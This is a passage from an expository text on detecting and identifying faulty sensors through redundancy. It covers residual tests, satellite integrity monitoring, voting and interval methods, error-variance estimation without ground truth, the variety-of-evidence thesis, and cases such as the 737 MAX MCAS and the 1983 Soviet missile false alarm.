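A monitor set to a false-alarm rate of 1% flags the difference, but one set to 0.1% does not. Gammelli and colleagues describe a more general form of the test, which compares each new measurement with the value the tracking software predicted. It can handle several quantities at once, such as distance and speed, and the number of degrees of freedom then equals the number of quantities.

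At 20 independent checks a second, a 1% false alarm rate means 12 false alarms a minute, and a 0.1% rate still means more than one. Reducing this to one false alarm in a thousand hours would require a threshold of about 32, and the camera and radar would then have to differ by almost 12 metres to trigger an alarm. A higher threshold also misses more real errors. If the camera has a constant error of 6 metres, a single check detects it 63% of the time at the 1% setting and 35% of the time at the 0.1% setting.

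Nearly all of the expected spread in this example comes from the camera, so the camera is a poor check on the radar, though the radar is a good check on the camera. A radar error of 2 metres is four times the radar's standard deviation but gives a squared ratio of only 0.94.

The second step also assumes that the two errors are independent. If they are positively correlated, for instance because both sensors shake on the same mount, part of the error cancels in the subtraction and the standard test is too lenient. With a correlation of 0.5, the variance would be 3.25 and the squared ratio 11.1, which exceeds even the higher threshold.

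The 1% is the probability that two working sensors, measuring the same object, differ by this much. The most common misreading of the test is to take this 1% for the probability that the sensors are working. An invented example shows how much the two probabilities can differ. Suppose that in 95% of comparisons the pairing is right and both sensors work, in 4.9% the software has paired different objects, and in 0.1% a sensor has a fault. Suppose also that a wrong pairing or a fault is equally likely to produce any difference up to 20 metres in either direction.

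| Difference | Normal noise | Wrong pairing | Sensor fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m | 68% | 31% | 0.6% |
| 10 m | 0.1% | 98% | 2% |

The larger difference practically rules out noise, but a wrong pairing is still 49 times as probable as a fault. Measurements of other objects can help distinguish the two, because a wrong pairing affects one object, while a misaligned radar or badly calibrated camera causes errors for every object the sensor detects, usually in a similar way.

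### Persistent errors and slow drift

The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to require several exceedances in a row. If a monitor set at 1% checks 20 times a second and sounds the alarm only after three consecutive exceedances, independent noise triggers it with a probability of about one in a million per check. That is roughly one false alarm every 14 hours instead of 12 a minute. The requirement delays the alarm by at least a tenth of a second. In practice the improvement is smaller, because successive readings aren't independent. A reflection that distorts the radar reading in one scan is usually still there in the next.

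Possenti and colleagues distinguish permanent, intermittent and transient faults, and point out that the observation window has to suit the type of fault. A rule that reports a fault only after three consecutive frames of disagreement will miss an interruption that lasts two frames.

The fault monitor for a robot arm in *AI Space Cortex* (2025), a project on autonomous machines for space exploration, has one tolerance for the size of an inconsistency and another for how long it lasts. The developers set both after looking at the hardware's normal noise, and on a real mission they would adjust them to balance false alarms against missed faults. Alarms can come well after a fault begins. *Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) applies a residual test over a window of recent readings to a team of four robots. Extra measurement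 noise that began on one robot at step 25 led to an alarm at step 36, and a slip that began on another at step 20 led to one at step 28.

Waiting for several alarms in a row doesn't help detect slow drift, and a higher threshold makes the drift harder to detect. Suppose the camera in the example has developed a constant error of 1 metre. A single check at the 1% setting raises an alarm about 2% of the time, which is hard to tell from the normal rate, and three alarms in a row remain very rare. The drift can go on for weeks before the residual regularly exceeds the threshold.

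Averaging the residuals makes a small constant offset easier to detect. If the errors are independent, the average of 100 residuals has an expected spread of 0.21 metres, so an offset of 1 metre stands out clearly after five seconds of data. Gammelli and colleagues recommend a moving average of the squared ratio for each sensor, which reveals several kinds of slow degradation, including increased noise without bias. The plain average is more sensitive to a small constant offset.

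Gammelli and colleagues also suggest letting the software learn small changes in alignment while the robot is running, which removes the disagreement and keeps the sensors useful. But software that treats every lasting disagreement as a change in alignment may also adjust to a failing sensor, and the residual will then look normal again. Gammelli and colleagues partly guard against this by letting the alignment change only slowly.

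### Finding the faulty sensor

A residual test on two sensors can show that something is wrong (fault detection), but showing which sensor is wrong (fault identification) takes more information. If the camera reads 40 metres and the radar reads 46, the difference is the same whether the camera is 6 metres too low or the radar 6 metres too high. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) makes this point about attacks on either sensor, and suggests comparing each sensor's reading with the value expected from the recent past.

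When a camera and a radar disagree, they don't show which of them is wrong, just as sailors with two chronometers couldn't tell which one to trust. A third sensor is the obvious solution. If a lidar also reads 46 metres, as the radar does, the camera is probably wrong. But logic alone doesn't show that the outvoted sensor is the faulty one. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026) explains Ray Reiter's theory of consistency-based diagnosis, which needs only a description of how a system behaves when it works. A diagnosis is a minimal set of parts such that assuming they are faulty removes the contradiction. When camera and radar disagree, there are two diagnoses, {camera} and {radar}. When the lidar agrees with the radar, there are still two: {camera} and {radar, lidar}. The second is also minimal, since neither a radar fault nor a lidar fault alone would explain the readings. One prefers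 the first because a single fault is usually more probable than two faults that happen to match, but this reasoning fails when the sensors share a cause of error.

*UAV-SEAD* (2026), which presents a collection of drone flights with anomalies, notes that detecting a fault is not enough for an autonomous system, which has to know what is faulty to choose a suitable response. For example, a drone with a bad height sensor can switch to another only if it knows which one is bad. Detection may be enough where the machine can safely stop.

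Sometimes the history of each sensor is enough to identify which one is wrong, without a third sensor. In an example from Gammelli and colleagues, a robot's camera repeatedly fails the residual test during a storm, while the radar continues to match the predicted motion. The software assigns the camera a larger error and relies more on the radar until the rain stops and the camera passes the test again. This works because rain makes the camera's readings erratic. A camera that was wrong by a constant amount from the start would be harder to identify.

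### Counting satellites

A satellite navigation receiver uses its measured distances to several satellites to work out its three coordinates and the error of its own clock. These are four unknowns, so it needs at least four satellites. With exactly four, the equations have a solution that fits even if one distance is wrong by a kilometre, and the receiver has no extra measurement to check the result against.

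With five satellites, a GPS receiver can leave out each one in turn and calculate five positions. If the positions differ by more than noise can explain, one of the distances is wrong. But each position fits its own four distances perfectly, so the receiver can't tell which position is correct. With six satellites, it can leave out each one in turn and check the remaining five against each other. Only the group without the bad satellite is consistent. This is why five satellites may reveal a large position error without showing which satellite caused it, while six may identify the satellite (National Academies, *The Global Positioning System*, 1995).

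In general, a system with k unknowns needs k + 1 measurements to detect a single fault and k + 2 to identify which measurement is wrong. The distance to the car ahead is one unknown, so a car needs two sensors measuring it to detect a fault and three to identify the faulty sensor.

In aviation, the method is called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). It has been known since the late 1980s, according to the *ARAIM milestone 2 report*, which covers its successor. *Predictive RAIM* (2009), a set of slides from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, explains that a barometric altimeter can replace one satellite. Detecting a fault then takes four satellites and the altimeter, and excluding it takes five and the altimeter. The altimeter measures air pressure, so a fault in a satellite's clock or signal can't affect it.

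A receiver that uses several national satellite systems together can see 25 to 35 satellites. *Fault Detection and Exclusion Using Solution Separation and Chi Squared RAIM* observes that this improves the checks but also makes it more likely that some satellite is faulty. The risk of two faults at once grows even faster. Five satellites form 10 pairs and thirty form 435, so if faults are independent and equally likely in every satellite, double faults become more than forty times as frequent. The minimums of five satellites to detect a fault and six to exclude the faulty one hold only for single faults.

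### Votes, medians and intervals

With three or more sensors, a machine can often produce a usable value without first identifying the faulty sensor. Suppose a dirty camera measures a distance as 30 metres, a lidar as 45.8 and a radar as 46. The average is 40.6 metres, which matches none of them. A majority vote discards the camera's reading and keeps the other two.

Voting is easy when sensors answer yes or no. Measured distances are rarely exactly equal, so a vote on them needs a tolerance, and this can leave the majority unclear. If readings within 2.5 metres of each other count as equal, then 40 metres agrees with 42, and 42 agrees with 44, but 40 doesn't agree with 44. A vote can also pick the wrong value if two of the three sensors make the same mistake.

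Using the median, or middle reading, requires no tolerance. In the example, the median is 45.8 metres, and it would be the same if the camera read 3 metres or zero. As long as fewer than half of the sensors are wrong, the median lies within the range of the correct readings. But the camera can be useless for months without affecting the output, leaving no protection when a second sensor fails. So the system should still check how far each sensor's reading is from the median and report large differences.

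Marzullo (1990), in *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors*, proposed a method that accounts for each sensor's accuracy. Each sensor reports an interval, such as "between 40 and 46 metres", and counts as correct if the true value lies inside it. If at most f of n sensors are wrong, the true value must lie in at least n − f of the intervals. The method finds all points that lie in at least n − f intervals and returns the shortest interval that covers them.

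Take three sensors, of which at most one is wrong:

| Sensor | Interval |
|---|---|
| A | 40–46 m |
| B | 45–49 m |
| C | 48–52 m |

Two of the intervals overlap between 45 and 46 metres, and two overlap between 48 and 49, so the result is 45 to 49 metres. A and C don't overlap, so one of them must be wrong. Since only one sensor can be wrong, B must be right, but the intervals don't show whether A or C has failed.

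This method doesn't use a probability distribution, which helps when nobody knows how a faulty sensor behaves. But somebody has to choose the width of the intervals and the number f. If the intervals for the camera and radar from the residual test extend three standard deviations either way, they are 34 to 46 metres and 44.5 to 47.5 metres. These overlap, so this method doesn't treat the difference as a contradiction, although the 1% test flags it.

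### A physical model as an extra sensor

When two sensors disagree, a third isn't always needed to tell which is wrong, because physics limits how correct readings can change. If a car drives towards a stationary obstacle at 20 metres a second and the obstacle was 50 metres away a second ago, it should now be 30 metres away. If the camera reads 30 and the radar 36, the calculation supports the camera's reading.

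*Real-Time Kinematics-Based Sensor-Fault Detection for Autonomous Vehicles Using Single and Double Transport* (2023) describes a method that detects faults by calculating the same quantity from different combinations of sensors and comparing the results. This is possible because the laws of motion connect position, velocity and acceleration. The method makes several such comparisons, each with its own set of sensors and its own error measure. In one test, strong noise with a standard deviation of 1 metre affected the radar from the twentieth second, and all the error measures rose above their thresholds. Only a radar fault would produce that pattern, so the method could identify the radar as the faulty sensor. In another test, an accelerometer began to drift after 30 seconds, and the corresponding error measure rose gradually until it passed its threshold.

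The robot arm in *AI Space Cortex* works on a similar principle, with a model that predicts what each sensor should report. The pattern of inconsistencies doesn't always identify a single faulty part. The developers call the components that could still be at fault an ambiguity group. In their arm, the sensor at the tip is in the same group as the part of the model that calculates the arm's geometry. More sensors in the right positions would have split the group, but the developers were working with an arm whose sensors were already in place.

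A physical model can also be wrong. The obstacle calculation assumes that the speed sensor is accurate, that the obstacle is standing still, and that the distance a second ago was 50 metres. If that distance came from the camera, the model isn't an independent check on the camera, and a constant camera error will also appear in the model's prediction.

### Error rates of recent monitors

A monitor should be judged by both its detection rate and its false-alarm rate, but few researchers publish both for a comparison between modalities. In *RACF*, Tsai, Rastgoftar and Hariri (2026) describe a system built for a small test car. A depth camera measures the distance to a stop sign, and a lidar checks it. The software converts the lidar distance to the camera's scale and calculates the difference between the two distances. If the difference is below a lower threshold, the software passes the camera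 reading on unchanged. If it is above an upper threshold, the software replaces the reading with a repaired one, adding a correction that a small network predicts from recent readings. Between the thresholds, it blends the original and repaired readings.

The lidar on this car has few returns and a coarse angular resolution, and its readings differed from the clean camera signal by about 0.6 metres (root mean square). They were accurate enough to show when the camera had gone wrong but too inaccurate to replace it, so the lidar is never used to supply the distance.

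Tsai and colleagues attacked the camera by covering the stop sign in the picture with a patch that prevents recognition. The car stopped in time at all 30 signs without the patch, at 5 of 30 with the patch, and at 24 of 30 with both the patch and the monitor. Most of the remaining failures happened when the patch stayed for three seconds, which was longer than the software could compensate for.

These results are for the whole system, however, and Tsai and colleagues don't give the share of bad readings that the comparison caught or the share of good ones that it flagged. They do report how well the size of the correction separates disturbed from undisturbed moments. The complete version scored 0.58 under strong disturbance, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They describe the raw difference between camera and lidar as a much better cue. The design also assumes that every large difference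 is a camera error. But the lidar distance comes from the nearest cluster of points, so if that cluster is a pedestrian instead of the sign, the software will alter a correct camera reading.

Monitors that stay within one modality offer more complete figures. *FlowCalib* (2026) looks for a misaligned lidar in the apparent motion of the surroundings. It recognised about 87% of the misaligned cases, but it also flagged 187 of 714 correctly aligned ones, or 26%. Results depended heavily on direction: for errors about one axis alone it detected 93%, and about another only 25%. *HEP Statistical Inference for UAV Fault Detection* (2026), which deals with chipped propeller blades on drones, shows the trade-off for a single detector:

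| Faults detected | False alarms |
|---|---|
| 80% | 20.4% |
| 90% | 46.0% |
| 95% | 69.4% |

Such error rates would be a problem in a car, because faults are rare. If one car in a thousand has a misaligned lidar and a single test has FlowCalib's error rates, only about one alarm in 300 is genuine. Repeating the test over many drives should help with alignment, which changes slowly, but only if the false alarms don't recur in the same cars.

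The shortage of figures is partly due to a shortage of data. Possenti and colleagues found few public recordings from several types of sensor with labels for sensor faults other than bad weather. Their simulator inserts 94 kinds of artificial fault into camera, lidar and radar data and records the type, frame and severity of each, so that others can measure detection rates and delays. A monitor that does well on inserted faults may not do equally well on real ones.

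### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, and they disagreed clearly before both of its fatal crashes. The sensors are small vanes, one on each side of the nose, that measure the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wing loses lift. Boeing had added an automatic function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the angle was high. MCAS read only one vane at a time and switched to the other on the next flight.

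On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a left vane that read about 21 degrees more than the right one, according to the final report of Indonesia's accident investigators. MCAS, which was using the left vane, repeatedly pushed the nose down and the pilots pulled it up again. After 13 minutes the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed soon after take-off, killing 157. According to the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report, the left vane on that aircraft read 74.5 degrees while the right one read about 15.

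A residual test would have flagged either difference at once. The two vanes can differ on a healthy aircraft, for example when it flies slightly sideways. But even if each vane is given a generous standard deviation of 2 degrees, the standard deviation of their difference is only 2.8 degrees, and 21 degrees is more than seven times that. The square of that ratio is about 55, and the threshold for a false-alarm rate of 0.1% is 10.83.

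The aircraft had software designed to warn the pilots when the vanes differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds, a threshold combined with a persistence rule. By mistake, the warning worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which Lion Air's didn't have. The warning was also only a message and had no effect on MCAS.

The Indonesian investigators concluded that relying on a single sensor made MCAS vulnerable to that sensor's errors (AirlineRatings, *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*). Bellamy (2019), summarising the 322-page report, counts 89 findings, including the sensor's improper alignment, gaps in pilot reporting and training, and weak oversight of the design. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, lists nine contributing factors and stresses that the disaster required the others as well as Boeing's part. The pilot James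 Albright (2019), in *case study lion air 610*, worries that the argument over blame may hide a need for better training. Still, comparing the vanes would have stopped the sequence of failures early, whatever the crew did.

Boeing has since redesigned how MCAS uses the sensors. The software now compares the readings from both vanes, and MCAS stays off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more with the wing flaps retracted. Comparing two vanes can't show which one is wrong, but pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS, so the software only needs to detect the disagreement.

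## Agreement as evidence of reliability

The redesigned MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX can act only while the two angle-of-attack vanes agree, so its safety depends on agreement being a good sign that both readings are right. It usually is, but sensors can also agree when they share the same error, such as two temperature sensors that both read 8 °C too low.

Agreement between sensors is evidence of reliability because a measurement has one right answer and usually many wrong ones. Two sensors that are both right must give the same answer, while two that are wrong for unrelated reasons will mostly give different answers.

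### One right answer and many wrong ones

Suppose the road ahead is divided into ten distance bands and a lorry is in one of them. A camera and a radar each report the right band 90% of the time. When either is wrong, it is equally likely to report any of the other nine bands, and the two sensors' errors are independent.

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Both right | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |
| Both wrong, same band | 0.1 × 0.1 × 1/9 ≈ 0.001 |
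| One right, one wrong | 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 |
| Both wrong, different bands | 0.1 × 0.1 × 8/9 ≈ 0.009 |

The sensors agree in the first two rows, whose probabilities add up to 0.811. If they agree, the probability that they are right is therefore 0.81/0.811, or about 0.999. An answer on which both sensors agree is wrong about one time in 730, compared with one time in ten for a single sensor.

If the camera and radar disagree, each has a probability of 0.09/0.189, or about 0.48, of being right. In the remaining 5% of disagreements, both are wrong. Confidence in either reading should therefore fall from 90% to about 48%.

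For sensors that are right with probability p and have m equally likely ways to be wrong, the general formula is

P(right | agreement) = p² / (p² + (1 − p)²/m).

If the only possible reports are "obstacle" and "no obstacle", m is 1, because two sensors that are both wrong must give the same wrong answer. Agreement still raises the probability of being right from 0.90 to about 0.988, but the remaining probability of error is about nine times as large as with ten bands. A third independent sensor that agrees reduces it further, but *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows that a rare hidden failure limits the reduction.

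The argument has three premises, and the results change a good deal if any premise is false. The first is that the errors are independent. If they instead have a correlation of 0.4, which is about the correlation between camera and lidar misses in Cao and colleagues' counts, the 0.988 falls to 0.948 under the joint-failure formula.

The second premise, that wrong answers scatter, holds better for false alarms than for misses. A radar ghost can appear anywhere, so a camera that makes an unrelated mistake will rarely put an object in the same place. But every missed pedestrian produces the same report, an empty road. Two sensors that agree on an object 43 metres ahead therefore give better evidence than two that agree that nothing is there. This is a problem because misses are more dangerous than false alarms.

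The third premise is that each sensor does better than chance, which is easy to meet with ten bands. Two sensors that are each right only 40% of the time are right 80% of the time when they agree, because their errors are spread over the other nine bands. With only two possible answers, 40% is worse than guessing, and agreement lowers the probability of being right to 31%.

The 0.988 also averages over agreement that the road is clear and agreement that there is an obstacle, which can differ greatly in reliability. Suppose an obstacle is present in one moment out of a thousand, and each sensor is wrong 10% of the time whether or not an obstacle is present. When both report a clear road, they are almost certainly right. When both report an obstacle, they are right only 7.5% of the time, because clear roads are so common that joint false alarms outnumber correct joint detections by twelve to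 one. Requiring the sensors to place the obstacle in the same one of ten positions rules out nine tenths of those false alarms and raises the figure to about 45%. So agreement on a rare event is strong evidence only if the sensors are very reliable or their reports are detailed enough that a chance match is unlikely.

### Measuring errors when nobody knows the truth

These calculations and the residual test for camera and radar all take each sensor's reliability as given. The direct way to measure reliability is to test the sensor where the answer is already known. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, give the example of an archaeologist who tests a dating technique on objects with dates chiselled into them. On a public road, nobody knows the exact distance to every car, but how often the sensors agree can still show how reliable they are.

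Suppose two equally reliable sensors answer yes or no and make independent errors. If they agree 82% of the time, each is right either 90% or 10% of the time, because 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Assuming that they do better than chance leaves 90%. If the two sensors may differ in reliability, their agreement rate isn't enough to determine both reliabilities. Three sensors form three pairs, and the agreement rates of those pairs are enough to determine all three reliabilities.

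The same idea works for readings on a scale. Let A, B and C be three readings of the same distance, each equal to the true distance plus an error. Subtracting B from A removes the true distance and leaves only the difference of the errors. As in the residual test, the variances of independent errors add up:

Var(A − B) = σ_A² + σ_B².

The other two pairs give similar equations. Adding the equations for the two pairs that contain A, subtracting the one for B and C, and halving the result gives

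σ_A² = ½ [Var(A − B) + Var(A − C) − Var(B − C)].

Suppose a long record of readings gives these variances, in square metres: 5 for A − B, 10 for A − C and 13 for B − C. The error variance of A is then (5 + 10 − 13)/2 = 1. The same calculation gives 4 for B and 9 for C. The sensors therefore have standard errors of 1, 2 and 3 metres, calculated without a separate measurement of the true values.

Physicists call this the three-cornered hat. Sjoberg, Anthes and Rieckh, in *The Three-Cornered Hat Method for Estimating Error Variances*, trace it to work on the random errors of atomic clocks, which cannot be checked against a better clock. The navigator's comparison of three chronometers shows which one disagrees with the others on a given day. The three-cornered hat goes further and estimates how large each clock's random errors usually are.

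Earth scientists use a close relative called triple collocation, which Stoffelen (1998) developed for measurements of wind over the sea. It allows for sensors that read on different scales, for example a radar that makes every distance 5% too long. Simple differences won't do here, because some of the true distance remains after the subtraction. Triple collocation uses covariances instead. Writing C_AB for the covariance of readings A and B, the error variance of A is

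σ_A² = C_AA − C_AB C_AC / C_BC.

The last term is the part of A's variation that comes from real changes in distance. Two sensors share that part, and the division by C_BC removes the effect of their different scales. Expressing all the errors in true metres still requires choosing one sensor as the reference for scale. *The Impact on Triple/N-Way Collocation-Based Validation of Remote Sensing Products* (Balasubramaniam and Ruf, 2025) reports simulations in which a reference whose scale was off by 20% shifted the estimated error variances by about 20%, while a constant offset in the reference made almost no difference.

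Rieckh and Anthes (2018), in *Evaluating two methods of estimating error variances using simulated data sets*, tested whether error variances can be estimated from two sets of readings instead of three. Their "two-cornered hat" method replaces the third set with an assumption about how the first two vary with the truth. On simulated humidity data, a constant error of 10% in one data set hardly affected the three-way estimates but ruined the two-way ones. On real data from weather balloons and satellites, some of the two-way error variances were negative and others were up to five times as large as the three-way estimates.

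### How correlated errors distort the estimates

If the errors of A and B instead have a covariance of 0.8 (a correlation of 0.4) and nothing else changes, part of their error cancels in the difference between A and B. The variance of that difference falls from 5 to 5 − 2 × 0.8 = 3.4. The other two variances are still 10 and 13.

| Sensor | True error variance | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.2 |
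| B | 4 | 3.2 |
| C | 9 | 9.8 |

The method makes sensors A and B, which share an error, look more accurate than they are, and makes C look less accurate than it is. In general, it subtracts the covariance between the errors of A and B from the estimated error variance of each, and adds it to the estimate for C.

The standard way to combine readings weights each one in proportion to the inverse of its error variance. A would get 73% of the weight with the true variances but gets 92% with the estimates. The combined value then depends almost entirely on A, whose errors B partly repeats, and the sensor that could have corrected A has little influence.

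The mistake can't be detected from the three numbers, because three independent sensors with error variances of 0.2, 3.2 and 9.8 would also produce differences with variances of exactly 3.4, 10 and 13. The method has three equations but six unknowns (three variances and three covariances), and it gets an answer only by setting the covariances to zero. If the covariance of A and B exceeded 1, the estimated variance for A would be negative. That is impossible, so it shows that something is wrong, but most distorted estimates look reasonable.

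Rieckh and Anthes tested how much worse the method's estimates get as errors become more correlated. They treated 1,460 humidity profiles above a site in Japan as the truth, added artificial errors to make three data sets, and correlated the errors of two of them. At a correlation of about 0.2, the estimated standard deviations were 9% and 12% too low for the correlated pair and 8% too high for the third data set. At about 0.45, they were 18% and 37% too low for the pair and about 15% too high for the third. A modest correlation therefore does limited harm, at least if the three data sets are of similar quality. In the invented example, however, A is so much better than the others that a correlation of 0.4 makes its estimated standard deviation 55% too low.

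Physically different instruments can also have correlated errors. Balasubramaniam and Ruf compared wind speeds from three satellite instruments, which used reflected navigation signals, radar echoes from the sea, and the sea's natural microwave radiation. Across about two million cases in which the instruments had measured nearly the same place within half an hour, every pair of instruments had correlated errors. They suggest that one possible cause is that developers used the same reference data to tune the software that converts raw signals into wind speeds.

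Their evidence somewhat overstates the correlation. They calculated each instrument's error as its difference from a weather model, so any error in the model appears in all the differences and makes them look related. The correlations changed when they used one of the instruments as the reference instead. Still, the suspicion about shared software is reasonable, and it applies equally to cars whose camera and lidar programs were trained on the same labelled recordings.

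One partial remedy is to choose sources carefully. *Assimilation of the SCATSAR-SWI with SURFEX* (2020), which applies triple collocation to soil moisture in Austria, considers the requirement met if the data were obtained and processed as independently as possible. This is sensible, but it is a judgement about where the data come from and doesn't measure the correlation. The other partial remedy is to use more than three sources. With six, each source belongs to ten groups of three, and each group gives a separate estimate of that source's error. Sjoberg (2019) compared such estimates for six sets of atmospheric data. They were close together above ten kilometres, which suggests that the errors there were independent, but further apart near the ground, which suggests that the errors there were correlated. An error common to all six would still go undetected, because it cancels in every difference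 between sources.

### Varied evidence and repeated evidence

The philosopher of science William Wimsatt argued in 1981 that scientists have good reason to trust "robust" results, meaning those that several independent methods reach. An object that one can see, touch and weigh is less likely to be an illusion than one that only a single instrument detects. This idea is now called the variety-of-evidence thesis. Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, state it as the claim that more diverse evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly, other things being equal. Hartmann and Bovens (2001), in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis and the Reliability of Instruments*, formulate it for instruments as the claim that positive results from several independent instruments should count for more than positive results from one instrument used several times.

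It sounds almost too obvious to need a proof, but Bovens and Hartmann showed that it is not always true. The trouble starts when nobody knows whether an instrument is reliable. In their model, an instrument is reliable with probability r, in which case it always reports the truth. Otherwise it is a randomiser, which gives a positive report with probability a whatever the truth is. Two positive reports about the same thing are better evidence if they come from two instruments only when

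(1 − a)(1 − r) < ½.

Suppose the initial probability of an obstacle is 10%, each radar has a 30% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable radar reports an obstacle at random in 10% of its readings. The condition then fails, because its left side is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. Two positive reports raise the probability of an obstacle to 76% if they come from two different radars, but to 83% if they come from the same one.

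A second obstacle report from the same radar is stronger evidence that the radar is reliable than a report from another radar would be. A radar that reports obstacles at random, and only rarely, will hardly ever report one twice in a row, so the repetition raises the probability that this radar is reliable from 30% to 81%. If the two reports come from separate radars, each radar has a 61% chance of being reliable. Bovens and Hartmann describe two opposing effects. Using independent instruments protects against a shared mistake, but repeated success with a single instrument builds trust in it. Repetition is more valuable when the instrument is doubtful to begin with and its false reports are rare.

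Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objected to modelling an unreliable source as a randomiser. Many unreliable sources have a constant bias, so they give the same answer at every reading. Suppose the unreliable radar in the example has a 10% chance of always reporting an obstacle, and otherwise never reports one. After its first positive report, a second is certain and adds no evidence. The probability of an obstacle therefore stays at 37% however many positive reports the single radar gives. With two radars, it is still 76%.

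For sensors, the right model depends on the type of fault. Electrical noise changes from reading to reading, so it behaves like the randomiser, and taking another reading is a real test. Mud, misalignment and a reflection from a guard rail stay in place, so they behave like Claveau's biased source. Most of the faults that worry carmakers are lasting, so the original thesis is better supported for sensors than Bovens and Hartmann's result might suggest.

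Even in Claveau's model, the thesis can fail when two sources share some but not all of their faults, though only if each source is at least 82% likely to be unreliable. Claveau and Grenier later found exceptions with much more reliable sources, in cases where the reports concern different signs of the same hypothesis.

Their numbers fit the following invented case. There is an even chance that a child is standing behind a parked van. The child's feet may show under the van, and the child's shadow may fall on the road beyond it. Each sign appears a third of the time if a child is there and 1% of the time if not. One camera program looks for both signs. It has a 75% chance of being reliable, and if it isn't, there is a 33% chance that it always answers yes.

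When the program reports feet, the probability of a child rises to 79%. A second report of feet doesn't change this, but if the program also reports the shadow, the probability falls to 67%. A real child seldom produces both signs, so two positive answers make it more likely that the program answers yes to everything. The probability of that rises from 8% at the start to 39% after the report of feet and 67% after the report of the shadow. More varied questions can thus weaken the case when one doubtful source answers them all. Two independent programs, one for each sign, would instead raise the probability of a child to 93%.

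In Claveau and Grenier's model, such reversals occur in 28% of the possible combinations of values when there is a single source. This figure doesn't estimate how often they occur in practice, because nobody knows which combinations are common. Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb".

*Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) questions both models' assumption that an unreliable instrument provides no relevant information. A misaligned radar still measures distance and speed correctly. Osimani and Landes point out in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis* that what consistent results show depends on how one thinks of unreliability. For an engineer, a list of the ways a sensor can fail is therefore more useful than a single failure rate.

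### Two-system confirmation in missile warning

The United States relies heavily on agreement between two physically different kinds of sensor to judge whether it is under nuclear attack. Satellites detect the infrared radiation from a missile's hot exhaust at launch, and radars on the ground detect the missile later, when it has risen above the horizon. The military calls this dual phenomenology, and the rule is that nobody should believe in an attack until both systems have detected it.

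*Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines the government's censored release of a 2011 US Strategic Command instruction on missile warning. Hayes describes dual phenomenology as a long-standing safeguard against false or misinterpreted warnings. The passages Hayes quotes are less strict than that safeguard. They define warning coverage as the ability to detect launches by both infrared and radar, and they leave the commander of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, to judge whether North America is under attack.

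Infrared and radar sensors typically raise different false alarms. Sunlight can look like a rocket's exhaust to an infrared sensor, but it produces no radar echo from above the horizon. In 1960, according to Russia Matters, the rising moon triggered a false warning of a Soviet missile on an American radar, but the moon doesn't produce a launch flash that an infrared sensor would detect.

A second system helps a great deal because a surprise attack is so improbable. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an attack on a given day is one in 100,000, that each system gives a false alarm on one day in a thousand, and that neither would miss a real attack.

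| Evidence on one day | Probability of a real attack |
|---|---|
| Satellite alarm only, before radar could respond | 1% |
| Both alarms, independent errors | 91% |
| Both alarms, error correlation of 0.01 | 48% |

The second row supports the rule, but the third gives reason for caution, because a correlation that would be hard to measure reduces a near certainty to an even chance. The calculation is somewhat too pessimistic, since two false alarms on the same day would seldom match in time, place and number of missiles.

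Working sensors can also expose false alarms caused by faults elsewhere in a warning system. In 1979, computer errors at several American headquarters produced a warning of 2,200 incoming Soviet missiles. The United States prepared its nuclear bombers for take-off before radar and satellite reports showed that there was no attack, according to the National Security Archive.

Waiting for agreement, however, makes it more likely that a real attack will be missed. If each system detects a real attack with a probability of 95% and their misses are independent, both detect it only about 90% of the time. Waiting also takes time that a government under attack may not have. Under the American instruction, speed takes priority in warnings of shorter-range missiles aimed at troops in the field. Hayes explains that commanders there accept more false reports in return for faster warning, because the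 flight times are short and their forces need time to react.

A car's situation is closer to the soldiers' than to the president's. If a camera and a radar each miss one pedestrian in a thousand, independently, a car that brakes when either reports a pedestrian misses one in a million. A car that brakes only when both do misses about 2,000 in a million, twice as many as with one sensor. Requiring agreement makes a report more believable, but it is a good rule for action only when a false alarm would be worse than a miss.

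### The Soviet false alarm of September 1983

*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) reconstructs a false alarm from infrared satellites that the Soviet Union had just added to its older radars. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of a bunker south of Moscow where officers checked the satellites' warnings. The system reported the launch of an American missile, then four more. At the time, Soviet leaders feared that a coming NATO exercise might be cover for an invasion.

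The probable cause was sunlight. The satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, viewed the American missile fields at a grazing angle, which its designers had chosen so that the atmosphere would absorb unwanted background light. But that night the sun, the satellite and Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana were almost in line, and high clouds over the base could have reflected sunlight straight into the sensor. Forden and colleagues present this as their best guess, and the geometry supports it.

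Petrov decided that the alarm was false and took no action, mainly because he expected an American attack to begin with a massive strike, not five missiles. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that he distrusted the new satellites and that the more reliable ground radars showed nothing unusual.

The four alarms after the first added little evidence, because the satellite was facing the same sun and the same bank of cloud each time. It was a biased source in Claveau's sense. Under Bovens and Hartmann's assumption, five alarms would be stronger evidence than one, because a system that gives rare false alarms at random would be very unlikely to produce five in a row.

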